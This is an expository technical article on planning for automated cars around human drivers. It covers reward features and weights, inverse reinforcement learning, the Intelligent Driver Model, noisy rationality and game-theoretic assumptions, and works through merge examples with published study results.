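# Planning Around Human Drivers with Approximate Reward Models

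## Why a car needs a model of the drivers around it

When an automated car merges, yields or crosses, the room it has depends on what other people on the road do, which depends partly on what the car does. The car's planner, the software that chooses its movements, therefore needs some way to predict their behavior. One method assumes that a driver (here always the human in the other vehicle) wants a few simple things, such as getting ahead, keeping to the lane and not crashing, and acts more or less to get them. An engineer writes these goals as a formula, and the planner uses it to predict how the driver would respond to each move the car might make. The formula has so few numbers that it may need little or no recorded driving, but it is only roughly true of any driver.

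In this invented but realistic example, a car must merge into dense traffic because its lane is ending. Vehicles in the next lane travel at 10 metres per second, with 12 metres of clear road between them. The car is 4.5 metres long and its planner requires 8 metres of clearance at each end, so it needs a gap of 20.5 metres. If the planner assumes that every vehicle will continue its present motion, it predicts that the gaps will stay at 12 metres, so the car waits for as long as the traffic lasts. But if the car edged over and the driver behind the gap slowed to 8 metres per second, the gap would grow by 2 metres every second and be wide enough in a little over four seconds. The planner misses this option because its predictions don't account for how the driver might respond to the car.

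### Moving obstacles and the freezing robot

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that autonomous cars traditionally predict where the other cars will go, then stay out of their way. They argued that this makes a car drive defensively and makes it hard for other people to read. Sadigh later wrote in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that the industry commonly assumes humans are external disturbances, like moving obstacles.

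The same failure had already turned up in robots that must cross a crowd of pedestrians. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied this "freezing robot problem." Once the environment passes a certain level of complexity, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

The obvious suspect is uncertainty. If the planner extrapolates each person's motion separately, its estimate of each position gets vaguer with every step ahead, until the places where somebody might be cover the whole floor. Several research groups accordingly tried to sharpen the predictions. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that sharper predictions cannot cure the problem in general, because it survives even perfect ones. Let c be the cost of a path, meaning its length plus penalties for collisions. Suppose the planner has the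 exact future paths f₁, …, fₙ of all n people. Its task is then to choose the robot's own path f_R so as to minimise

c(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ)

with f₁ to fₙ fixed. The floor does not get any bigger. Each additional person takes up more of it, so the lowest achievable cost rises, and in a dense enough crowd no acceptable path remains. Uncertainty makes matters worse, since it spreads each person over more of the floor, but it is not the root of the trouble. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder will block such a robot even if both would gladly part to let it through.

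People get through crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman built a predictor that assumes everyone, including the robot, will do this, and tested it in a study of 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that version.

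The argument also applies to cars, though the numbers do not, since they come from pedestrians, who can sidestep. An ending lane is, if anything, a clearer case than a cafeteria, because the car has no way around. The failure also occurs on roads that are not packed. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea to milder symptoms at lower densities, such as an automated car creeping across an intersection, and cites a threefold loss of performance at densities below the point where a robot freezes.

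A car that waits is not necessarily safe. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes the obstacle approach as physically safe but inefficient. But on one of Trautman's runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of the way of people it could have passed between.

### Rewards, features and weights

To predict help, or its absence, a planner needs some account of when a driver gives it. A *reward* is a number that scores how much a driver likes a course of action. It is built from *features*, which are measurable ingredients such as forward progress, distance from the lane's edge or closeness to another car. Each feature has a *weight*, which fixes how much it counts for this driver. In the usual form, which Sadigh and colleagues use, the reward is a weighted sum:

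R_H = w · φ(x, u_H, u_R)

Here x is the state of the road (positions, speeds and headings), u_H is what the human does, u_R is what the automated car (the "robot") does, φ is the list of features, and w is the list of weights.

A single weight in the model can change which action the planner expects from a driver. Suppose the car starts to move into the gap, and the driver behind it can hold speed or brake. Holding speed yields 10 units of progress and a closeness of 0.8, while braking yields 8 units of progress and a closeness of 0.1. If closeness carries a penalty weight k, holding scores 10 − 0.8k and braking scores 8 − 0.1k. Braking scores higher when k is above about 2.9, so a driver whose k is 5 lets the car in, but one whose k is 2 does not. If the planner assumes a k of 5 for a driver whose true k is 2, it expects the driver to brake and steers the car into a gap that doesn't open.

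The planner does this calculation over a *planning horizon*, the length of future it considers, which may be a few steps or several seconds. Typically it computes a whole sequence of moves, carries out the first, observes what the driver actually did, and computes again. A bad prediction therefore does not commit the car to an entire bad plan, though in a tight merge the first move may already be a serious mistake.

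Weights can come from an engineer's judgement or from recordings of people driving, called *demonstrations*. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), an algorithm searches for the weights under which the recorded behaviour would have been a good choice. IRL does not always need much data. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) used sixteen 13-second examples of simulated driving, which is at most three and a half minutes per driving style. People played an aggressive driver who cut others off, an evasive one who drove fast but kept clear of other cars, and a tailgater. Driving generated from the learned rewards resembled recordings not used for learning, both in average speed and in time spent close to other cars. This comparison tested general style, not whether the rewards predict that a particular driver will brake at a particular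 moment.

### Three ways to predict a driver

The simplest way to predict a driver's motion is to extrapolate it, usually by assuming that the driver will keep the present speed and heading. This takes almost no computation and is good enough much of the time. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) therefore built a planner that uses the simple model by default and switches to one that takes more computation when a critical manoeuvre comes up. But extrapolation cannot represent the car's influence on the driver, because the prediction is the same whatever the car does. Sripathy and colleagues point out that a car will merge into a tight gap only if its model includes the driver's tendency to yield.

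A black-box model is a function, usually a neural network, fitted to recorded behaviour without assuming that drivers have goals. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) used a small network with three layers of 128 units. It predicted the driver's plan from the recent movements of both vehicles, the current state and the car's own plan. Because the car's plan is an input, such a model can capture the car's influence on the driver if the recordings contain enough examples of it. But a planner that optimises against the fitted model steers the car into situations unlike the recorded ones, and the model is less accurate there. An error rate of ε on the test data can grow to the order of εT² over a horizon of T steps.

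The third option, the reward model, assigns the driver a reward and predicts the action that scores best (or, in softer versions, actions that score well). Sripathy and colleagues classify two-player games separately, but these also assign the driver a reward. They differ in how much the driver reasons about the car. The hope for reward models is that what drivers want changes less between situations than how they move. A driver who dislikes collisions on one road will dislike them on the next, even in situations that nobody recorded.

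A predictor can account for interaction by making people's paths depend on the robot's chosen path, but Trautman warned that if it assumes everybody gives way, the robot becomes obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He preferred to predict the robot and people jointly, with neither having priority. The 2016 planner is of the kind he distrusted, because it treats the driver's response as following from the car's plan. A reward model weakens his objection, since the modelled driver yields only when yielding scores better. But it does so only to the extent that the weights are right, and a weight like k in the example above is easy to get wrong.

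Some manoeuvres depend less on accurate prediction. Swamy and colleagues first tried a task in which the car approached a driver from behind to get the lane cleared, and found that most wrong predictions still led to the correct plan. Capturing the car's influence on the driver only mattered much once they designed a different task, in which the car merged in front of the driver.

Companies with cars on the road have largely taken the black-box approach, using a great deal of data. The system in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) has one large learned model whose final stage both predicts other road users and generates the car's own trajectories, while a separate layer checks those trajectories. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the same arrangement. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained Waymo research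 models on 447,000 hours of driving. From 5 seconds of history, the models predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users together, step by step, so that each one's next movement depends on what all the others have just done. Accuracy improved as a power law in computing effort, and driving in reactive simulation improved with it. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo says it prefers to learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors", and a hand-written reward is clearly a human prior. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, report that imitation of recorded driving, reinforcement learning and learned world models are increasingly common in deployed vehicles. Freeway merging is still not a settled matter, however. In November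 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after they drove into construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides in every market while continuing on surface streets, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*.

### What "without demonstration data" can mean

Next to 447,000 hours, a predictor that works "without demonstration data" sounds remarkable. How remarkable depends on which of four things the phrase means.

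An engineer can set the reward model's weights by hand instead of fitting them to data. Swamy and colleagues made their simulated driver this way, adjusting the weights until it drove plausibly in a series of scenarios. The weights reflect human behaviour only through the engineer's sense of what looks plausible, with no measurements to support them. A single set of weights also describes only one driver. Rahmani and colleagues make a related criticism of the older rule-based models in traffic simulators, which capture aggregate traffic but struggle with differences between individuals.

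(b) The planner has data from other drivers but none from this one, so it uses reward weights fitted to other people. In the founding work of this kind, Sadigh and colleagues learned the driver's reward through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from demonstrations collected in a driving simulator. The main worry is that the new driver is unlike the people in the recordings, and watching the new driver for a while may help.

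(c) *Data from people driving alone.* Swamy and colleagues first trained their models on data from their simulated human driving on an otherwise empty road, so that the models would begin with the basics of lane keeping and speed but nothing about how drivers influence each other. In a reward model, the closeness feature stays at zero on an empty road, so every value of k fits the recordings equally well, however many hours are recorded.

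(d) *The model uses no human data.* The modelled drivers learn only by practising in a simulator, often among copies of themselves (self-play). They may become very competent and still settle on habits about who yields to whom that no human shares.

A planner that did well under (b) had weights that reflected real people's trade-offs between progress and safety, so its success is fairly weak evidence of how well a planner with hand-set weights would do. The 2016 results are good evidence that planning against a driver's response can work, but much weaker evidence that it can work without the recordings.

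## Writing down what the driver wants

An engineer who has no recordings must supply both the features and the weights for the weighted sum. Mistakes in the features are harder to fix, because no choice of weights can make up for a missing feature.

### The usual features

Most published lists look alike. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt the reward from the 2016 planner, which has four features: a preferred speed, keeping the lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Swamy and colleagues used a similar list and added a limit on how sharply the driver accelerates or steers. If every feature is a penalty and every weight θ is positive, the reward is

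R_H = −(θ_speed·f_speed + θ_lane·f_lane + θ_edge·f_edge + θ_control·f_control + θ_car·f_car)

added up over the planning horizon. Typical formulas are:

| Feature | Penalty at each moment |
|---|---|
| Desired speed | (v − v_des)² |
| Lane centre | 1 − exp(−d² / 2σ_lane²) |
| Road edge | exp(x − x_right) + exp(x_left − x) |
| Control effort | exp(a − a_max) + exp(ω − ω_max) |
| Other cars | exp(−½[(Δx/σ_x)² + (Δy/σ_y)²]) |

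Here v is speed, x the position across the road, d the distance from the lane centre, a the acceleration and ω the turning rate. Δx and Δy are the distances to the other car across and along the road, and each σ sets how far a penalty reaches.

Squaring the speed error penalizes small deviations very little and large ones heavily, so driving 4 m/s too slowly carries sixteen times the penalty of driving 1 m/s too slowly. It also treats too fast and too slow alike, and requires a guess at the driver's desired speed. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses the speed limit, which suits a cautious driver better than a hurried one. Swamy and colleagues instead rewarded every metre of forward progress equally, which avoids the guess but means that something else has to set the top speed.

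The lane penalty is an upside-down bell curve (a Gaussian). It pulls the modelled driver towards the lane centre most strongly at a distance of σ_lane and more weakly further out, so the driver can leave the lane when there is enough to gain. A squared penalty would pull harder with every metre, and the driver would hardly ever change lanes.

The exponentials for the road edge and for control effort stay small until the driver nears a limit, then grow about 2.7-fold with each further unit. But braking makes the acceleration *a* negative, so the control term barely penalises hard braking. The model therefore overstates how willing people are to brake hard, which is dangerous for a planner that relies on them to do so. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) avoided this problem in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by penalising the absolute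 size of the acceleration, along with jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

The penalty for being near another car is at most θ_car per time step, even if the two cars overlap completely, so a modelled driver with enough to gain will drive straight through the other car. θ_car has to be high enough to prevent this, but ordinary recordings contain few crashes and so are little help in choosing it. Huang and colleagues fitted their other weights to data but set the collision weight to −10 by hand, because this made their model more accurate.

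The sideways reach of this penalty, σ_x, matters a lot in a merge. Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt one version of the model, which did poorly on highway recordings. Its penalty takes effect only once a vehicle crosses the lane marking, so if a car edges towards the line to get a driver to make room, the model predicts no reaction until the car has crossed.

### Distance or time

The Gaussian measures closeness in metres, so a driver 10 m behind another car gets the same penalty at 10 m/s, where the gap lasts one second, as at 30 m/s, where it lasts a third of a second. In *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021), an automated car-following controller with a safety rule based on distance alone never hit the car ahead in simulation, but at high speed it followed too closely to leave time for surprises. The paper fixed this with a minimum *time headway* (distance divided by speed)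 of 0.4 seconds, the shortest in the driving data.

Drivers' behaviour is another reason to measure gaps in time rather than distance. According to *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026), the smallest spacing that drivers keep rises almost in proportion to speed. Huang and colleagues therefore used a penalty of exp(−h), where h is the time headway. For the 10 m gap, the penalty is 0.37 at 10 m/s and 0.72 at 30 m/s.

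The choice of penalty also affects how soon a modelled driver yields. Braking reduces a time-based penalty immediately, because speed is in the denominator. It reduces a distance-based penalty only after the gap has grown, so if the planning horizon is short, the modelled driver may have no reason to brake.

However, time headway fails in slow traffic. As speed approaches zero, the headway goes to infinity and the penalty vanishes, even if the bumpers almost touch. Merges from an ending lane often happen at these speeds, so a time-based feature also needs a fixed standstill distance. Time headway also doesn't account for how fast the gap is closing, and it covers only the direction of travel. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning* has a separate penalty, in metres, for vehicles alongside.

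### A merge with two drivers

This merge is simple enough to solve by hand. The car cuts in 10 m ahead of a driver who wants 20 m. The driver can shed u m/s and stay that much slower than the car for T = 2 s, which opens the gap by 2u metres and leaves it 10 − 2u metres short. The driver's reward is

R(u) = −θv·u² − θc·(10 − 2u)²

where θv is the weight on lost speed and θc the weight on missing distance. At the best response the slope is zero:

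−2θv·u + 4θc·(10 − 2u) = 0, so u* = 20θc / (θv + 4θc)

When θv = 1, an attentive driver (θc = 1) slows by 4 m/s and ends up 18 m behind the car, while a distracted driver (θc = 0.1) slows by 1.43 m/s and ends up 12.9 m behind. These numbers are illustrative.

Only the ratio of the two weights affects u*, so there is one number to set. An error in that ratio matters most when the driver reacts weakly. Doubling θc from 1 to 2 adds 0.9 m to the final gap, while doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 1.6 m.

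A low θc is also a slightly odd way to describe distraction, because distracted drivers presumably dislike crashes as much as anyone but have noticed less. The low weight reproduces their weak reaction, but it becomes inaccurate as soon as they look up.

### Tuning by eye

The simplest way to set weights is to adjust them until simulated driving looks right, as Swamy and colleagues did. Each weight has a meaning, so an engineer can argue about its value.

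An easy way to check a reward's weights is to work out the trade-offs they imply. *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021) gives the automated car a reward that includes −200*d*² for being *d* metres from the centre of the target lane, −100*a*² for accelerating at *a* m/s², and −1,000,000 for a collision. Accelerating at 1 m/s² is therefore penalised as much as being 0.7 m off centre, a trade-off that a passenger might dispute. A collision is penalised as much as being 71 m off centre, which is large enough to effectively rule collisions out.

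Tuning gets harder as a reward gains more terms. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes tuning as laborious, error-prone and hard to carry over to new situations, and proposes letting a model trained on images and text score how well a scene matches a verbal description of good driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight sanity checks to the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found several recurring flaws. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no general method for validating such rewards other than these eight checks. It also judged that one of them, whether the reward encourages unwanted behaviour, is impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

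These criticisms concern an automated car's own reward. A reward used to predict a driver must also match how a real person drives. Plausible-looking simulation is a weak test of that, because a simulated driver looks plausible whether they slow by 1.43 m/s or 4 m/s for a merging car.

### Borrowing from car-following models

Traffic engineers have spent decades measuring how people follow one another, and their numbers are free to use. The usual source is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It computes a driver's acceleration from their speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead, and the speed Δv at which the gap is closing:

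acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + v·τ + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

On an empty road only the part with v₀ matters: the driver accelerates at up to a and eases off on nearing the desired speed. Behind another vehicle, the driver compares the actual gap s with a desired gap s*, and brakes sharply if s is much smaller. The desired gap consists of a standstill distance s₀, a time gap τ multiplied by speed, and an allowance for closing speed that depends on b, the braking the driver finds comfortable. Treiber and colleagues used these typical values:

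| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | desired speed | 120 km/h |
| τ | time gap | 1.6 s |
| a | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |
| s₀ | standstill distance | 2 m |
| δ | how acceleration fades near v₀ | 4 |

At 40.5 km/h (11.25 m/s) the desired gap is 2 + 18 = 20 m, the same as in the merge example. Treiber and colleagues simulated a vehicle that starts 10 m behind a queue moving at that speed. The formula gives an initial braking of 2.2 m/s². But once the driver is slower than the vehicle ahead, Δv turns negative, the desired gap shrinks, and the braking fades. Stepping the equations forward shows that after two seconds the driver has slowed by only about 1.3 m/s and the gap is about 12 m. This response is weaker than the distracted driver's, and the merge example would need a θc of about 0.06 to match it.

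How much room drivers want and how urgently they want it are separate quantities. An engineer who took the 20 m from the IDM and then guessed θc = 1 would predict a gap of 18 m, whereas the IDM gives 12 m.

There is plenty of fairly consistent evidence on how much room drivers leave. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) puts the usual time gap at roughly 1 to 3 seconds. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) gives a mean headway of 1.42 s on highways, and the one driver it plots in detail kept longer and more variable headways on local roads. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving-simulator study of 63 people, who spent 28.5% of their following time at gaps below 1.5 s when about a fifth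 of the other vehicles were automated trucks. The share fell to 18.1% when about four-fifths were, because people kept longer gaps behind trucks. Such figures are directly comparable only if they all include or all exclude the length of the vehicle ahead, which adds about half a second at 10 m/s.

Official recommendations are a worse source. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) fitted a curve to the headways in 1,341 recorded car-following episodes, and the curve peaks near 1.3 s. By that curve, about two-thirds of headways are shorter than the 1.8 s Germany recommends, and about one in nine is shorter than 0.9 s, the point below which Germany imposes fines.

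There is much less evidence on urgency, because most of these measurements come from steady following rather than unsteady situations such as cut-ins. Chen and colleagues cite an emergency-braking experiment in which four car-following models, each calibrated to the individual driver, all underestimated how hard people braked. They also warn that when car-following models are fitted in simulators, their structure carries over to real roads but their parameter values do not.

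Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, found that an IDM driver with the standard values who approaches a stationary vehicle at 120 km/h starts to slow down more than 1,000 m away, although 366 m is enough to stop comfortably. At the end of the stop, the driver rolls slightly backwards. Typical accelerations in newer recordings also seem to be 1.2 to 2.0 m/s², well above the standard 0.73. The IDM describes a single lane, so the engineer still has to decide when a merging car becomes "the vehicle ahead", and in a merge that decision may matter more than any of the six parameters.

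### Asking people to compare

People can also reveal weights by choosing between two trajectories, which is easier than demonstrating either of them. As *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) sets out, a person who prefers trajectory A to trajectory B implies that w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) is positive. Each answer therefore cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. (People answer inconsistently, so in practice that side becomes less likely instead of impossible.)

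In the earlier choice between holding speed and braking for a merging car, picking braking implies that a person's closeness weight k is above 2.9. Suppose that in the next question, braking gains the same extra distance but loses 3.5 units of progress instead of 2. If the person now picks holding speed, k is also below 5, so the two answers together place it between 2.9 and 5.

When there are many features, the questions need to be chosen carefully. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) generates them in batches, because computing the single most informative question each time keeps people waiting. The most informative pairs of trajectories can also look unlike anything a driver would do, so *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) shows only trajectories that are optimal for some candidate set of weights.

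The method suits situations that are too rare or too dangerous to record. Its weakness as a driver model is that the answers describe how people want the agent to behave. *APReL* (2021), a software library for such queries, defines the learned reward this way. That is the right target for a car that serves the person, but not for predicting how the same person drives when they are late for work and someone cuts in. Asking "which would you do?" helps a little, though the answer is still only a stated intention.

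### Using a range

If no method determines a weight's value, the planner can consider several values. In the merge example, the predicted final gap is between 12.9 and 18 m for θc from 0.1 to 1, so a plan that works for every gap in that range doesn't require a more exact value of θc. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) similarly keeps a probability distribution over the weights of an automated car's own reward, instead of treating the designer's numbers as final. Randomised weights serve a related purpose in training driving policies.

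One set of weights is probably too few. In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) learned a distribution of cost functions from real driving and found that it captured the variety of drivers better than a single function did. They could use data to determine how wide the distribution should be. Without data, the width is a guess, and if it is too wide, the car becomes timid again and waits at the end of its lane.

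Planning for many weight settings takes less time than it might seem, because a computer can process them together. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* reports 2.6 planned trajectories per second one at a time, but 158 per second in batches of 500. The implementation tested is still far too slow for a moving car.

### Hand-tuned against fitted weights

In direct comparisons, fitted weights do better than hand-tuned ones, though the margin varies a lot. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) started from a reward that a Volkswagen motion-planning expert had tuned and used IRL to adjust it to human driving. On a test route, the average distance between the planned path and the human's fell by 22% on a straight segment and by 4% on a curvy one, where the expert's tuning was evidently already good. But the scenes were static and object recognition was switched off, so the comparison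 did not test the weight on other cars, which is the one that matters for a merge.

*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning* used Waymo's recordings of real traffic and found that weights fitted to about 10,500 examples matched the recorded driving significantly better than weights an expert had set from experience. The driving to be matched was always that of Waymo's own vehicle, chosen because it did not drive aggressively, so the result is weak evidence about impatient people.

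Huang and colleagues compared fitted rewards with borrowed rules on 100 highway drivers. After five seconds, predictions from a reward fitted to the individual driver were off by 2.07 m on average, and those from a reward fitted to 20 drivers together were off by 2.68 m. The IDM, with tuned parameters and a companion rule for lane changes, was off by 4.50 m, hardly better than assuming constant velocity (4.99 m). Some of the reward models' lead surely comes from the scoring, which used the best of their three most likely trajectories but only a single trajectory for the IDM.

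These studies make it likely that hand-set weights are worse than fitted ones, but they don't show how much worse in a merge. None of them measured how well a driver model with hand-set weights predicts a person's reaction to a car cutting in.

The same data show that better weights cannot fix the errors caused by a missing feature. Huang and colleagues included a feature for the braking that a driver's move forces on others. When they removed it and refitted the remaining weights, the error of the shared reward rose from 2.68 to 3.41 m. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) similarly found that a reward fitted to 100 lane changes on a California interstate reproduced human driving better when it included a term for courtesy. An engineer who includes only speed, lane and collisions assumes that drivers don't care about inconveniencing others. In a merge, that assumption directly affects whether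 the model predicts that they will let the car in.

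## Specifying how the driver chooses

Predicting what a driver will do requires a reward to rank the options and assumptions about how the driver chooses among them. The merge example used the best response, which assumes that the driver always finds and takes the highest-scoring action. It also assumed that the driver looks exactly two seconds ahead and knows what the car is about to do. Each assumption has alternatives, and replacing one can change a prediction as much as changing a weight in the reward.

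### How consistent the driver is

The usual replacement for a perfect optimiser is *noisy rationality*, in which a driver takes better actions more often but not always. The formula follows from two assumptions. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the first to Luce's choice axiom from mathematical psychology, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Each option then has some positive desirability, and the driver picks it with a probability equal to its share of the total. The second assumption is that only differences in reward matter, so that adding 5 points to every option changes nothing. Desirability must then grow exponentially with reward, which gives

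P(u) = exp(βR(u)) / Σ exp(βR(u′)), or P(u) ∝ exp(βR(u))

where the sum runs over all the actions u′ open to the driver. The parameter β sets how consistent the driver is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the driver approaches the best response. In the earlier choice between holding speed and braking, a driver whose closeness weight k is 5 scores 6 for holding speed and 7.5 for braking. This driver brakes 54% of the time at β = 0.1, 82% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 3.

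In the merge example the driver chooses from a continuous range of slowdowns u. The reward there is quadratic and peaks at u*, so it can be rewritten as

R(u) = R(u*) − (θv + 4θc)·(u − u*)²

The first term is the same for every u and cancels out of the probabilities. What remains is

P(u) ∝ exp(−β(θv + 4θc)·(u − u*)²)

which is a normal distribution centred on u*, with variance 1/(2β(θv + 4θc)). At β = 0.1, the standard deviation is 1.0 m/s for the attentive driver and 1.89 m/s for the distracted one, whose reward curve is flatter. The final gap varies by twice as much. The model also gives a 22% chance that the distracted driver doesn't slow at all and closes the gap instead.

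The distribution is bell-shaped because the reward is quadratic. With the Gaussian collision penalties used in most published models, it can have two peaks, one for yielding and one for getting past before the car moves over. A planner that uses only the average would then predict an action between the two, which the driver is unlikely to take.

### Why β cannot be separated from the weights

Behaviour alone is not enough to determine β, because the formula contains only the product of β and R. Multiplying every weight by ten and dividing β by ten therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, a driver with β = 0.1 and θv = θc = 1 behaves exactly like a driver with β = 1 and both weights at 0.1.

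Researchers who fit weights to recordings therefore fix β by convention. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which models how drivers signal to each other during lane changes, sets it to 1. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) leaves it out of the formula. The convention is harmless when there are recordings, because erratic driving produces smaller fitted weights.

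An engineer without recordings has no such protection, because the merge example fixed only the ratio of the weights, not their overall size. If the engineer sets θv = 1 for convenience and copies β = 1 from a published model, the attentive driver's standard deviation drops from 1.0 to 0.32 m/s, without any reason to think drivers are that consistent. Borrowing the weights as well can make the error larger. In a driver model with β = 1, the −100*a*² acceleration penalty quoted earlier from an automated car's reward would alone hold a driver's acceleration to a standard deviation of 0.07 m/s², far steadier than people drive. The time step also matters. If the planner adds up the reward every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.2, the totals double, which has the same effect as doubling β.

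It is probably better to start from the spread. An engineer who believes that attentive drivers in this merge vary by about 1 m/s can solve the variance formula for β and get 0.1. That is still a guess, but anyone who has watched traffic can dispute it. Without data, then, β and the overall scale of the weights are both assumptions, and only their product affects the prediction. (With some observations of the driver at hand, a planner can adjust β as it drives.)

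### How far ahead the driver looks

With a general planning horizon T in place of two seconds, the best response in the merge example becomes

u* = 10Tθc / (θv + T²θc)

Cutting the horizon T from two seconds to one lowers the distracted driver's slowdown from 1.43 to 0.91 m/s but raises the attentive driver's from 4 to 5 m/s. The distracted driver has less to gain from braking, while the attentive driver still wants to make up most of the missing distance and has less time to do it. So a wrong horizon can make the planner overestimate or underestimate how much a driver will slow down, depending on the weights.

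There is little evidence about how far ahead a driver model should plan. Dragan describes a robot that hands objects to people and models them as taking whatever grip is most comfortable at that moment, even if they must then twist an arm to put the object down. The robot can use this short-sighted model to offer the object so that the comfortable grip is also a good one later. It is unclear whether drivers are equally short-sighted. Li and colleagues model drivers as choosing among 3-second trajectories, although the lane changes they studied typically took about 15 seconds. Letting the modelled driver choose again at every step hides some of the difference, but it doesn't help with a driver who slows now to leave room for a truck that will need it in ten seconds.

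### Who reacts to whom

The third choice is what the driver believes about the car. Suppose the car can merge or wait, and the driver can yield or hold speed, with these invented scores:

| | Driver yields | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Car merges** | car 3, driver −1 | car −10, driver −10 |
| **Car waits** | car 0, driver −1 | car 0, driver 0 |

In *leader-follower* play, the driver knows the car's plan, treats it as fixed and responds to it. Sadigh and colleagues built their planner on this assumption, and *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* relaxes it by making the driver's response only noisily optimal. If the car merges, the driver does better by yielding, so the car merges. But if the engineer makes the driver the leader, the driver holds speed and the car waits. The scores are the same in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because the engineer changed who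 is assumed to commit first.

In a *simultaneous equilibrium* (a Nash equilibrium), neither side leads, and each does as well as it can given what the other does. The table has two such outcomes in which both sides act predictably: the car merges and the driver yields, or the car waits and the driver holds speed. The theory doesn't determine which one this driver expects. Dragan gives this ambiguity as one of three reasons not to solve the full game. The others are that the computation is intractable and that people don't make everyday decisions this way.

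Leader-follower play avoids these problems, but it assumes the driver knows what the car will do. A real driver who sees a car edging over cannot know whether it will finish the merge or give up. The modelled driver also never tries to influence the car, for instance by speeding up to close the gap. Li and colleagues warn that a planner which assumes the other driver only reacts may become aggressive. They argue this but did not measure it. The table shows how it could happen, since the car's plan depends on the driver backing down, and the scores give the driver no better reply.

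A third approach limits how deeply each side reasons. In a *level-k* model, a level-0 driver ignores how others might respond, a level-1 driver responds to others as if they were at level 0, and so on. In the table, suppose a level-0 car merges and a level-0 driver holds speed. A level-1 driver expects the car to merge, so they yield, and a level-1 car expects the driver to hold speed, so it waits. A level-2 driver expects the car to wait, so they hold speed, and a level-2 car expects the driver to yield, so it merges. Two level-1 road users therefore get stuck, and two level-2 road users collide. Unlike an equilibrium, the model can represent people who misjudge each other.

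*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) combines these levels with noisy rationality. At each level, the driver assumes that everyone else reasons one level lower, and picks an action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's expected long-run reward. The algorithm starts by treating all levels as equally likely. After each observed action, it raises the probability of the levels that made that action likely and fits the reward weights at the same time.

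They tested it on recordings of forced merges, using 30 for fitting and 15 for testing, against two methods that fix the reasoning in advance:

| Assumption about drivers | Average distance from the real trajectories | Correct on who yields |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Assigned leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

With 15 test merges, the last column would correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct, so the large lead rests on a small sample. The leader-follower method was also at a disadvantage because it had each driver respond to the other's recorded path, so both tried to accommodate each other. A planner would not have this problem because it makes only the human the follower. The result is therefore better evidence against assigning roles when fitting rewards than against planning with a follower model.

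Reusing the fitted weights is a bigger concern, because a weight fitted under one assumption about who reacts to whom may not mean the same thing in a planner built on another. When levels were inferred, the weights for the driver with the right of way mostly favoured progress and comfort. When everyone was assumed to be at level 1, the same recordings gave that driver weights that favoured safety and comfort. When roles were assigned, the weights settled in one of two clusters, one stressing safety and the other progress, depending on the random starting point.

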